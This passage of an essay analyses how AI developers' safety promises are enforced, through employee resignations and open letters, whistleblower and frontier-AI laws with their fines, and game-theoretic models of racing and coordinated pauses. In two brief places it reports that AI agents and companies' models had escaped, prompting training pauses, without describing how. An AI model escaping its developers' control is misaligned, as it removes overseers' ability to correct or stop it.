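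They did lead to a change in OpenAI's secrecy terms. The company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and documents showed that it had used their shares to pressure them to sign, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Kokotajlo refused, although the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

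OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had never taken back shares an employee had already earned and never would. But a threat to take shares can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and Gizmodo reported that most of the people who left had signed. After the documents became public, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and backed away from them after the criticism of OpenAI.

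In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, "A Right to Warn". They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", as The Hill reported. Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and six stayed anonymous.

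The signers wanted companies to promise not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, not to retaliate for such criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and the public. These promises would make it easier to expose breaches of other promises. The signers didn't accuse any company of breaking a particular promise. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Of the companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy by the summer of 2025.

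Former employees had more influence when they could appeal to someone with power over the company. In April 2025, 12 of them asked to file arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They feared that OpenAI's planned restructuring would end the non-profit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Former employees also wrote to state officials who could challenge the restructuring. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The officials' legal powers probably mattered more than the letters, but the former employees could tell the officials what OpenAI had promised its staff.

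### Did anyone leave over Anthropic's revision?

No Anthropic employee seems to have publicly resigned because the company dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Some people may have left quietly or turned down a job there. Critics said people had made career decisions because of the commitment, but Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples.

Anthropic's staff should have been more willing to enforce this promise than any other, because it was the company's best-known commitment and employees had defended it in public for years. But some of those employees thought the revision was right, so they had no wish to punish the company for it. An employee who disagreed would have struggled to find a frontier developer with a stronger promise, since OpenAI's framework also had an escape clause. Leaving would have made sense mainly for someone prepared to stop building frontier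 models.

### A letter that chief executives could sign

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They didn't threaten to leave or ask their employers to slow down.

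No company's promise was directly at stake. The letter's signers accepted that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which was also Anthropic's reason for weakening its pause commitment five months earlier. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's comparison of the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These shares don't show how many would resign over a broken promise. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed takes little courage, yet 267 of the 1,134 people on the list on 28 July were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) count in a saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier*.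 The signers also disagreed among themselves. One Google employee thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter may matter more for what employees learned about each other. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. In the example of the ten researchers, a person waiting for two colleagues is more likely to act if she knows that hundreds share her worry, though she still doesn't know how many of them would give up their jobs.

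Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to their employees' growing concern. But both companies had plenty of reason to pause anyway, because their models had escaped. Neither company is known to have changed its safety framework because of the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

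On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He was therefore not punishing the company for a promise it had already broken. He had been there only four months, having joined after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. He doubted its broader promise to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

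He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, which makes his warning more believable than one from somebody who had already been paid. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he criticised OpenAI too. He also gained a large audience, with more than 115 million views of his post within about a day, though he couldn't have counted on that.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote that senior employees tended to be the most worried. Anthropic evidently let its staff say alarming things in public, which OpenAI's old departure terms had discouraged. But their decision to stay suggests that even very worried researchers may not resign if they think a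 rival would be more careless.

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published the essay in which he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The resignation may not have been the reason, since the July letter and the escapes by AI agents had been putting pressure on both companies for weeks. Anthropic didn't promise to pause improving its models, which Coxon had suggested companies might need to do, at least temporarily, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

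### Why more people don't leave

Shares give employees a reason to stay, and to stay quiet, particularly before they can sell. Suppose a researcher will receive shares worth $5 million if she stays at her company for six more months, and would give up $1 million to avoid working for a company that breaks its promises. If the company breaks one now, she will stay for the six months and then leave. A company therefore risks fewer resignations by breaking a promise shortly before a large share sale than shortly after it.

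Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, and Nolan reported that the offering could value it at close to $2 trillion. Many employees probably had more to lose by leaving that summer than ever before. Once they can sell their shares, they can better afford to resign, but those who keep their shares will still lose money if a pause or their own criticism lowers the price.

Companies also end up with employees who trust their leaders, because people who don't are less likely to join and more likely to leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would resign over a broken safety promise. Once they have left, the company can break its next promise without losing anyone, unless it has hired more people like them. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 made Anthropic's staff more concerned about safety on average, and OpenAI's less so.

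A threat to resign is more believable when rivals would hire the researchers who leave. It also threatens more damage, since the company would lose them to a competitor. But if every developer is equally ready to hire, the company that broke its promise can quickly find replacements. The threat is strongest when researchers refuse as a group to work for that company and a more careful rival has room for them.

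### Reporting a breach without resigning

A researcher can also report a breach without quitting. One report may be enough, so hundreds of colleagues don't have to act together. If ten people know about a breach and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 20%, that rises to 89%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, since each may assume that somebody else will report it, or see that nobody has and keep quiet too.

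California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and may not punish them for doing so. The law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so these employees are protected when they report a breach of one.

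Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, and must send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report. The European Union's AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

These protections would have done little for Coxon. He trained models, so he may not have been in the group the California law singles out. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations to the government, but he went to the public, and he was warning about where the race was heading rather than reporting a violation. Protection from retaliation also doesn't replace the shares a person gives up by resigning.

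Internal channels are quicker and let staff share confidential details, but they work badly if the leaders who receive the report decided to break the promise. Anthropic has had a channel for reporting violations of its safety policy for years. In October 2024, it also promised in that policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. That promise is useful to a researcher who wants to speak publicly, but Anthropic can revise the policy.

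### When AI does the research

The July letter's signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, researchers will lose much of their power to enforce promises. In the earlier example, the company would lose 200 points if all its researchers left, and 20 if 10% did. If AI systems could do three-quarters of the researchers' work, those losses would fall to 50 and 5. The company would then benefit overall from breaking a promise to gain 10 points, even if 10% of its researchers left in response.

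Researchers' power may not change steadily as AI takes over more of their work. If AI lets 20 people do the work of 200, each of the 20 becomes much harder to replace, and a few of them could stop a project by walking out. But the company can choose those 20 for their loyalty and pay them enough to keep them. Their power also lasts only until AI systems can do their jobs, so researchers who want stronger commitments have a reason to press for them early.

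Automation also reduces the number of people who would know about a breach. If each person independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, cutting the number who know from ten to three lowers the chance of a report from 65% to 27%.

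## When the law puts a price on a published promise

A false statement stops being cheap talk once a court or regulator can make the speaker pay for it. A dishonest company then risks a fine that an honest company making the same statement does not face.

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise but would have a probability q of paying a fine F. The fine deters the company only if q × F is greater than G. In the three-step game, the careless developer was 7 points better off releasing a dangerous model in a close race. A 10% chance of paying an 80-point fine amounts to an average loss of 8 points, so the developer would hold the model back. A 20-point fine would deter the developer only if the chance of paying it were above 35%.

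The chance that a company is fined for breaking a published promise can be small, because someone has to discover the breach, an official has to decide to sue, and a court has to agree. If the probabilities of these steps are 50%, 20% and 60%, the company has a 6% chance of paying, and the fine has to be about 17 times the gain from the breach to deter it.

### Deception and statements to investors

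US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks this could give the voluntary accord signed at the White House some force, because the FTC might punish companies that break their public commitments. It also complains that nobody knows what the sanctions would be, or whether a favourable audit would protect a company from a lawsuit.

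The FTC has enforced published promises about privacy. In 2012 it finalised a settlement with Facebook, which it had accused of breaking its privacy promises. The settlement included no fine, but in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Safety promises are harder to enforce as consumer protection. The FTC has to show that a claim would matter to customers, and a promise to pause mostly protects people who aren't customers. The company may also have meant the promise when it made it, so breaking it doesn't prove that the company lied. It is easier to prove that "we tested this model for biological risks" was false than that "we will pause if our safeguards fall behind" was insincere.

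Companies that sell shares also risk lawsuits if they mislead investors about something important. Anthropic's share prospectus of November 2026 therefore gave it a stronger reason to be accurate about safety. But investors generally sue over losses, and breaking a promise to pause might raise the share price. They would have a better case if a company claimed to have safeguards it lacked and its shares fell after an accident exposed this. American courts also tend to dismiss claims about statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

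### Laws about safety frameworks

Newer laws deal with safety frameworks directly. The first in the United States was California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

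| Law | Main duty | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a detailed framework and comply with it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2028 for these duties |
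| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 for the fines, in the Act as adopted in 2024 |

The state duties in the table apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of SB 53 in the AGORA database of AI laws, also forbids these companies to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same ban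 and exception.

The EU fines work differently, because the Act doesn't simply require a company to obey its own framework. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines if a developer breaks the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, or fails to provide information that officials properly requested.

### Accusations and lawsuits

Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53. A group such as The Midas Project can accuse a company in public, but it can't sue for these fines.

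Its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex shows what a case might involve. OpenAI released the model in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. Gallagher points out that OpenAI, in the introduction to its safety report, said it was activating the safeguards associated with the model's "High" cybersecurity rating. On page 29, OpenAI acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It called the framework ambiguous and read it as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

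If that framework is the one OpenAI must follow under SB 53, and if The Midas Project reads it correctly, the release violated the law. An honest misreading by OpenAI might not be a complete defence, because the law's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its safety work, not a failure to comply with its framework.

A list of public accusations and lawsuits up to December 2026 would probably be incomplete, because California exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports under SB 53 from its public records law. State officials don't have to publish summaries of these reports until 2027, and the summaries will be anonymised and combined.

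### Comparing the fines with revenue

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, close to the run rate that Gallagher reported for Anthropic in spring 2026. California's maximum fine for one violation would be 0.005% of that, or about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. But the EU bases its limit on the previous financial year's revenue, so a fast-growing company faces a lower limit. If this developer had revenue of only $5 billion the year before, the EU could fine it at most $150 million.

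On these figures, the developer could easily afford California's fine, but whether the fine would deter it depends on what it would gain from the breach. If leaving out a required report would save it $200,000 in staff time, a 30% chance of a $1 million fine is enough to deter it. If releasing a model before its safeguards are ready would gain it $500 million, California's fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. The EU's $600 million fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 83%.

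The maximum penalty also depends on the number of violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them, so a lawyer could argue that releasing one unsafe model was a single violation or that each broken commitment in the framework was a separate one. If a court counted 20 violations, the limit would rise to $20 million, still far below $500 million.

A court case can also hurt a company beyond the fine. Lawyers may obtain internal documents, and a judge's ruling could settle whether the company broke its promise. People who had found its excuse reasonable might then stop trusting the company.

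Lawmakers had considered much larger fines. California cut the fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have limited fines to a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limits as 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have been as high as $100 million. Such limits rise as companies spend more on training, so they are more likely to keep up with what a company could gain by breaking a promise.

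Companies may also expect federal law to override the state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but didn't propose that federal law require safety frameworks. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that an override will take effect before a case against it is finished, its expected fine falls by half.

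### Why fines can make promises vaguer

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Even a careful company has this reason, because it might break a precise promise by accident, for example by missing a deadline or misunderstanding its own test results.

Suppose a careful company earns 5 points of goodwill by promising not to release a model that completes five out of ten listed cyberattacks, and would earn 4 points by promising "appropriate" safeguards. With no legal liability, it makes the precise promise. Now suppose the company is liable, and has a 5% chance of breaking the precise promise by accident and losing 40 points in fines, legal fees and bad publicity. That promise is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 points. The vague promise is almost impossible to break, so it is still worth about 4 points, and the company makes that one instead.

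Outsiders could change this by giving companies less credit for vague promises. If a promise of "appropriate" safeguards earned only 2 points of goodwill, the careful company would go back to the precise promise. Lawmakers can also demand more detail. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each of ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the security of model weights, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

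A court could also interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. OpenAI would then have gained less by calling its framework ambiguous. But judges may be reluctant to interpret wording this way when the result is a fine, because a company should be able to tell beforehand what would break the law.

Fear of fines can't explain all the vague language in safety frameworks. The twelve companies whose frameworks contained many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" had all published a framework before California passed its law. Companies already had good reasons to be vague, including uncertainty about which tests work and a wish to keep their options open.

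### Anthropic's separate compliance document

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. She works for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, but Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to Anthropic, also note that the company wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties.

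Anthropic kept its detailed promises where a breach would be harder to punish and put more general statements where the state could fine it, as one would expect from a company that wants to limit its legal risk.

Keeping the two documents separate may still have been better for the public than combining them. If Anthropic had been legally bound by everything in its voluntary policy, it might have removed the ambitious parts. It also revises that policy often, and could reasonably want a more stable document for regulators. Having two documents is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid keeping its promises, and stronger evidence that SB 53 gives companies little reason to put their best promises in the legally binding text.

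Anthropic's voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so the state could sue if Anthropic claimed in this policy to have safeguards that it didn't have. An official might also argue that the policy is a legally binding framework. SB 53's definition of a framework covers "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the policy.

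Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's voluntary policy became less binding too. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that missing its own safety goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Legal liability is probably not the main reason for this wording, since Anthropic had already moved its legal promises into another document.

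An auditor who checks compliance can't fix a weak framework. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors who have no financial interest in them and whose pay doesn't depend on the result. The developers must publish the auditors' reports, with redactions where necessary. These rules should make breaches easier to discover. But Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because she believes the company designed it to be easy to follow. California's final law, SB 53, doesn't require outside audits, although a State Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required them annually from 2030.

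### Companies can still change the text

A company can avoid a fine for breaking its own framework by changing the framework first. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a significant change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't have to announce the change in advance or get anyone's approval. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

As with an escape clause, a large penalty for breaking a promise does little if a company loses less by rewriting the promise, so doubling the fine might make no difference. A law requiring companies to give a period of notice before weakening their frameworks would help more.

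SB 53 would therefore probably have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment even if its voluntary policy had been its legal framework. The company would have needed to publish the new text and a justification that wasn't misleading, which it did anyway.

Under the law, a developer can't withdraw its framework altogether, and the framework must still cover all ten subjects. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for most of them, so a developer can replace a strict threshold with a looser one.

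Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, has argued that this freedom may be a strength, because AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to let companies correct outdated tests, but a weaker one for letting them relax a threshold days before releasing a model that would have crossed it.

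## Whether rivals would hold back if others did

Fines and lost contracts can keep a developer to its word by making a breach expensive. Rivals can also make the promise easier to keep by holding back themselves, since the developer then loses much less ground. But it may still break its promise if it could gain a lot by racing while they hold back.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back their next model until its safeguards are ready or race ahead. The table shows how many points one developer gets for each combination of choices, and the other developer's points work the same way.

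| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5 points, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, since it gets 5 points instead of 4 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 points, although both would prefer that they both hold back and get 4. Talk doesn't change this, because even a developer that completely believed its rival's promise to hold back would still race.

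If racing alone is worth only 3 points, the developers are in a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. A developer now prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races, so it has to estimate the chance, p, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p points on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is at least as good when p ≥ 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will race, but it would hold back if something its rival said raised the estimate to 70%.

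The more rivals a developer has, the more confident it must be in each of them. Suppose it has five rivals and holding back is worthwhile only if all of them do it. If they decide independently, the developer must be about 92% confident that each will hold back to reach the required 2/3 chance that all five will (0.922⁵ ≈ 2/3). If it is 80% confident in each, the chance that all five hold back is 33%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If four of the rivals would copy the fifth, 67% confidence in that one would be enough.

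### Why a racer would promise to hold back

An objection Robert Aumann made in 1990 applies to promises in this stag hunt. A developer that plans to race gets 3 points if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it will promise to hold back, just as a developer that plans to hold back would. The rival therefore can't tell from the promise what the developer will do.

One reply is that the promise's credibility depends on when the developer decides whether to race. If it has already decided to race, it has good reason to lie. But if it promises first and decides afterwards, it will see that, once its rival believes the promise, holding back is worth 4 points and racing only 3. The rival can work this out too, so it may believe the promise.

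In a 1992 experiment, Russell Cooper and three colleagues tested whether talk helps players coordinate. Players chose between a safe option worth 800 points whatever their partner did and a risky one worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, no pair in the later rounds earned 1,000 points each. When one player could announce an intended choice, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 91% did.

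This was a weak test of Aumann's objection, because a player who chose the safe option got 800 points whatever his partner chose, and so gained nothing by misleading him. In 2000, Gary Charness reported an experiment with payoffs that rewarded lying. Messages still helped players coordinate when the sender wrote the message before choosing, but helped less when the sender chose first. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that messages from both players also helped less when a liar stood to gain.

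AI companies often make statements after they have decided what to do. A company that has ordered its chips and told investors when to expect the next model is like the senders in Charness's experiment who chose their action before sending their message. If it says the industry should slow down, its rivals should be more sceptical than if it hadn't yet committed its money.

### Which game are the companies playing?

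In a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies might neglect safety because they expect their rivals to. They wrote that cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. Trust corresponds to the probability p, and the other four conditions correspond to the four numbers in the table. In the stag hunt, improving any one of those numbers by one point lowers the trust a developer needs from 67% to 50%.

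*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a gloomier model, in which safety precautions slow each team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner causes a disaster if it has taken too little care. Suppose everyone knows that one team's lead is 30% of the slowdown that full precautions would cause. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the second team will drop almost any precaution to win. The leader can then take only 30% of full precautions and still win, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team considers a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, the leader can take 60%, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The model doesn't include promises, but it suggests that hostility between companies makes restraint harder.

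Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's policy revision in February 2026, denies that the race is a coordination problem. He thinks most developers are racing because they want to, and would keep racing even if their rivals were willing to slow down. Such a company might value everyone racing at 4 points and everyone holding back at 2, so no promise from a rival would make it stop.

Others think the companies would hold back if they trusted each other more. In 2023 the AI researcher Katja Grace compared them to people on thin ice who can see riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but someone may sprint because he thinks his neighbour is about to. OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' safety standards fits this view, although a company that simply wanted to race could make the same complaint.

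These people may disagree mostly about how dangerous the race is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 points if it goes well, and a disaster would leave everyone with 0. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% values racing alone at 4.5 points, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma. One that puts the chance at 40% values it at 3 and is in a stag hunt. If a disaster is worth −10 points instead of 0, a chance of about 13% is enough to lower the value to 3. Evidence that AI is dangerous to everyone, including its developer, can therefore make rivals' promises more useful.

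A larger prize has the opposite effect. If racing alone were worth 20 points when it went well, and a disaster again counted as 0, a developer would prefer to hold back with its rival only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 80%. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. If a company believes the prize is that large, it and its rivals will find it hard to trust each other.

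The longer a slowdown lasts, the more rivals a developer has to trust. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier. If so, each mainly needs to trust the other during a short delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A year's delay could therefore let Chinese companies catch up, and American developers would have to trust them too.

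### Voluntary commitments in a model race

The model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* combines promises with penalties. Two developers each choose to work safely or unsafely for a whole race of about 100 rounds. In the main example, a safe developer loses 1 point a round, while an unsafe one loses none and works 1.5 times as fast. The developers share 4 points a round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins 10,000 points, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

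If the chance of disaster is 60%, each developer averages about 51 points a round when both work safely and 31 when neither does. A developer that works unsafely alone gets 61 and its safe rival gets less than 1, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster rises to 75%, working unsafely alone earns only 38 points, and the race becomes a stag hunt.

For a small cost per round, developers can agree beforehand to work safely. The model has five strategies:

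- **Punishing committer:** agrees, works safely if the other agrees too, and punishes a partner that cheats.
- **Non-punishing committer:** does the same but leaves the punishing to others.
- **Cheat:** agrees and then works unsafely.
- **Open risk-taker:** refuses to agree and works unsafely.
- **Independent safe developer:** refuses to agree but works safely anyway.

A punished developer slows down, and the punisher loses some speed too. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Developers tend to copy the strategies of whoever is doing well.

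With these numbers, if the chance of disaster is below 33%, the group does better by taking the risk, and open risk-takers dominate. Above 78%, developers learn to work safely without an agreement. Between these figures, the group would be better off working safely, but developers tend to drift into unsafe work. Commitments help most in the lower part of this range, where committers who punish cheats dominate. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats can survive.

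The agreement also allows developers to take risks openly without punishment, which is useful if the risk turns out to be low. A rule that punished all unsafe work could discourage them from taking risks that were worthwhile for the group.

Part of this result doesn't carry over to the most serious AI risks. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, but an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm everybody. The model also assumes that somebody can punish a developer that cheats, which critics of voluntary promises doubt.

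AI companies have some ways to slow each other down. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, Anthropic is a major buyer of data-centre capacity from Elon Musk. If Anthropic broke an agreement, Musk could in principle withhold computing power, though he would lose revenue, much as the punisher in the model loses speed. But few developers have this much power over a rival, and contracts may prevent those that do from using it.

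### "We will if they will"

A developer can try to avoid holding back alone by promising to hold back only if its rivals do. In a stag hunt, two such promises may be enough for both developers to hold back, because each wants to do so once it is confident that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain a point by racing while the other held back, so a conditional promise needs something to enforce it.

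If developers can quickly see what their rivals are doing, they can enforce the promise themselves by starting to race again. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma accrue evenly over a year. A developer that cheats and is noticed after a month gets 5 points a year for one month and 2 points a year for the other eleven, or 2.25 points. If both had held back, it would have got 4. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a developer will hold back even if it thinks there is only a 9% chance that its rival will.

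If detection takes six months, the developer again needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back. If it takes more than eight months, cheating is worthwhile even against a rival that is certain to hold back. The calculation assumes that a developer that resumes late can catch up. If AI soon does most AI research, a few weeks' lead could become impossible to close, and even detecting cheating within a month might be too late.

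A conditional promise can also leave everyone waiting for someone else. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that companies could verify in June 2026. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* described Anthropic's pledge that month as applying only if every rival did the same, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would refuse.

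A developer can break the deadlock by going first for a limited time. For example, it could hold back unconditionally for six weeks and keep holding back only if its rivals joined in. It would then risk losing six weeks instead of the whole race. Its rivals could also see it give something up before they had to decide whether to join.

Outsiders need to be able to judge whether a promise's condition has been met. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI decides that none of its rivals is both value-aligned and safety-conscious,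 it can keep competing with all of them without breaking its promise.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause after a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, a trigger that would be easier to check. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure encourages it. In stronger versions, developers agree together to pause, share an auditor whose findings trigger the pause, or have a legal duty to test and stop.

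The agreements that would give companies the most confidence in each other may be illegal. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. Felstead warned that antitrust law might prevent the pause Anthropic had in mind. A company takes less legal risk if it announces a delay on its own and hopes that others will follow, but its rivals then have less reason to rely on the delay.

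### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access regardless of what its rivals did, but that limits on the pace of AI progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law hindered this. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination would let companies take this time without giving up their commercial advantage.

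Amodei had sounded less hopeful in January. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's essay from that month as saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei evidently thought it was at least worth asking them to slow down.

His rivals responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. But the endorsements differed in what they required of each company.

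Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure people about safety. That removed an excuse for delay, but he didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down.

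Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities would be very different from slowing research. If companies kept improving their models but released fewer of them, rivals would find it harder to see who was racing. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) describes an idea Musk had already put forward in July, which would partly address this problem by having developers give competitors early access to their models to look for security risks.

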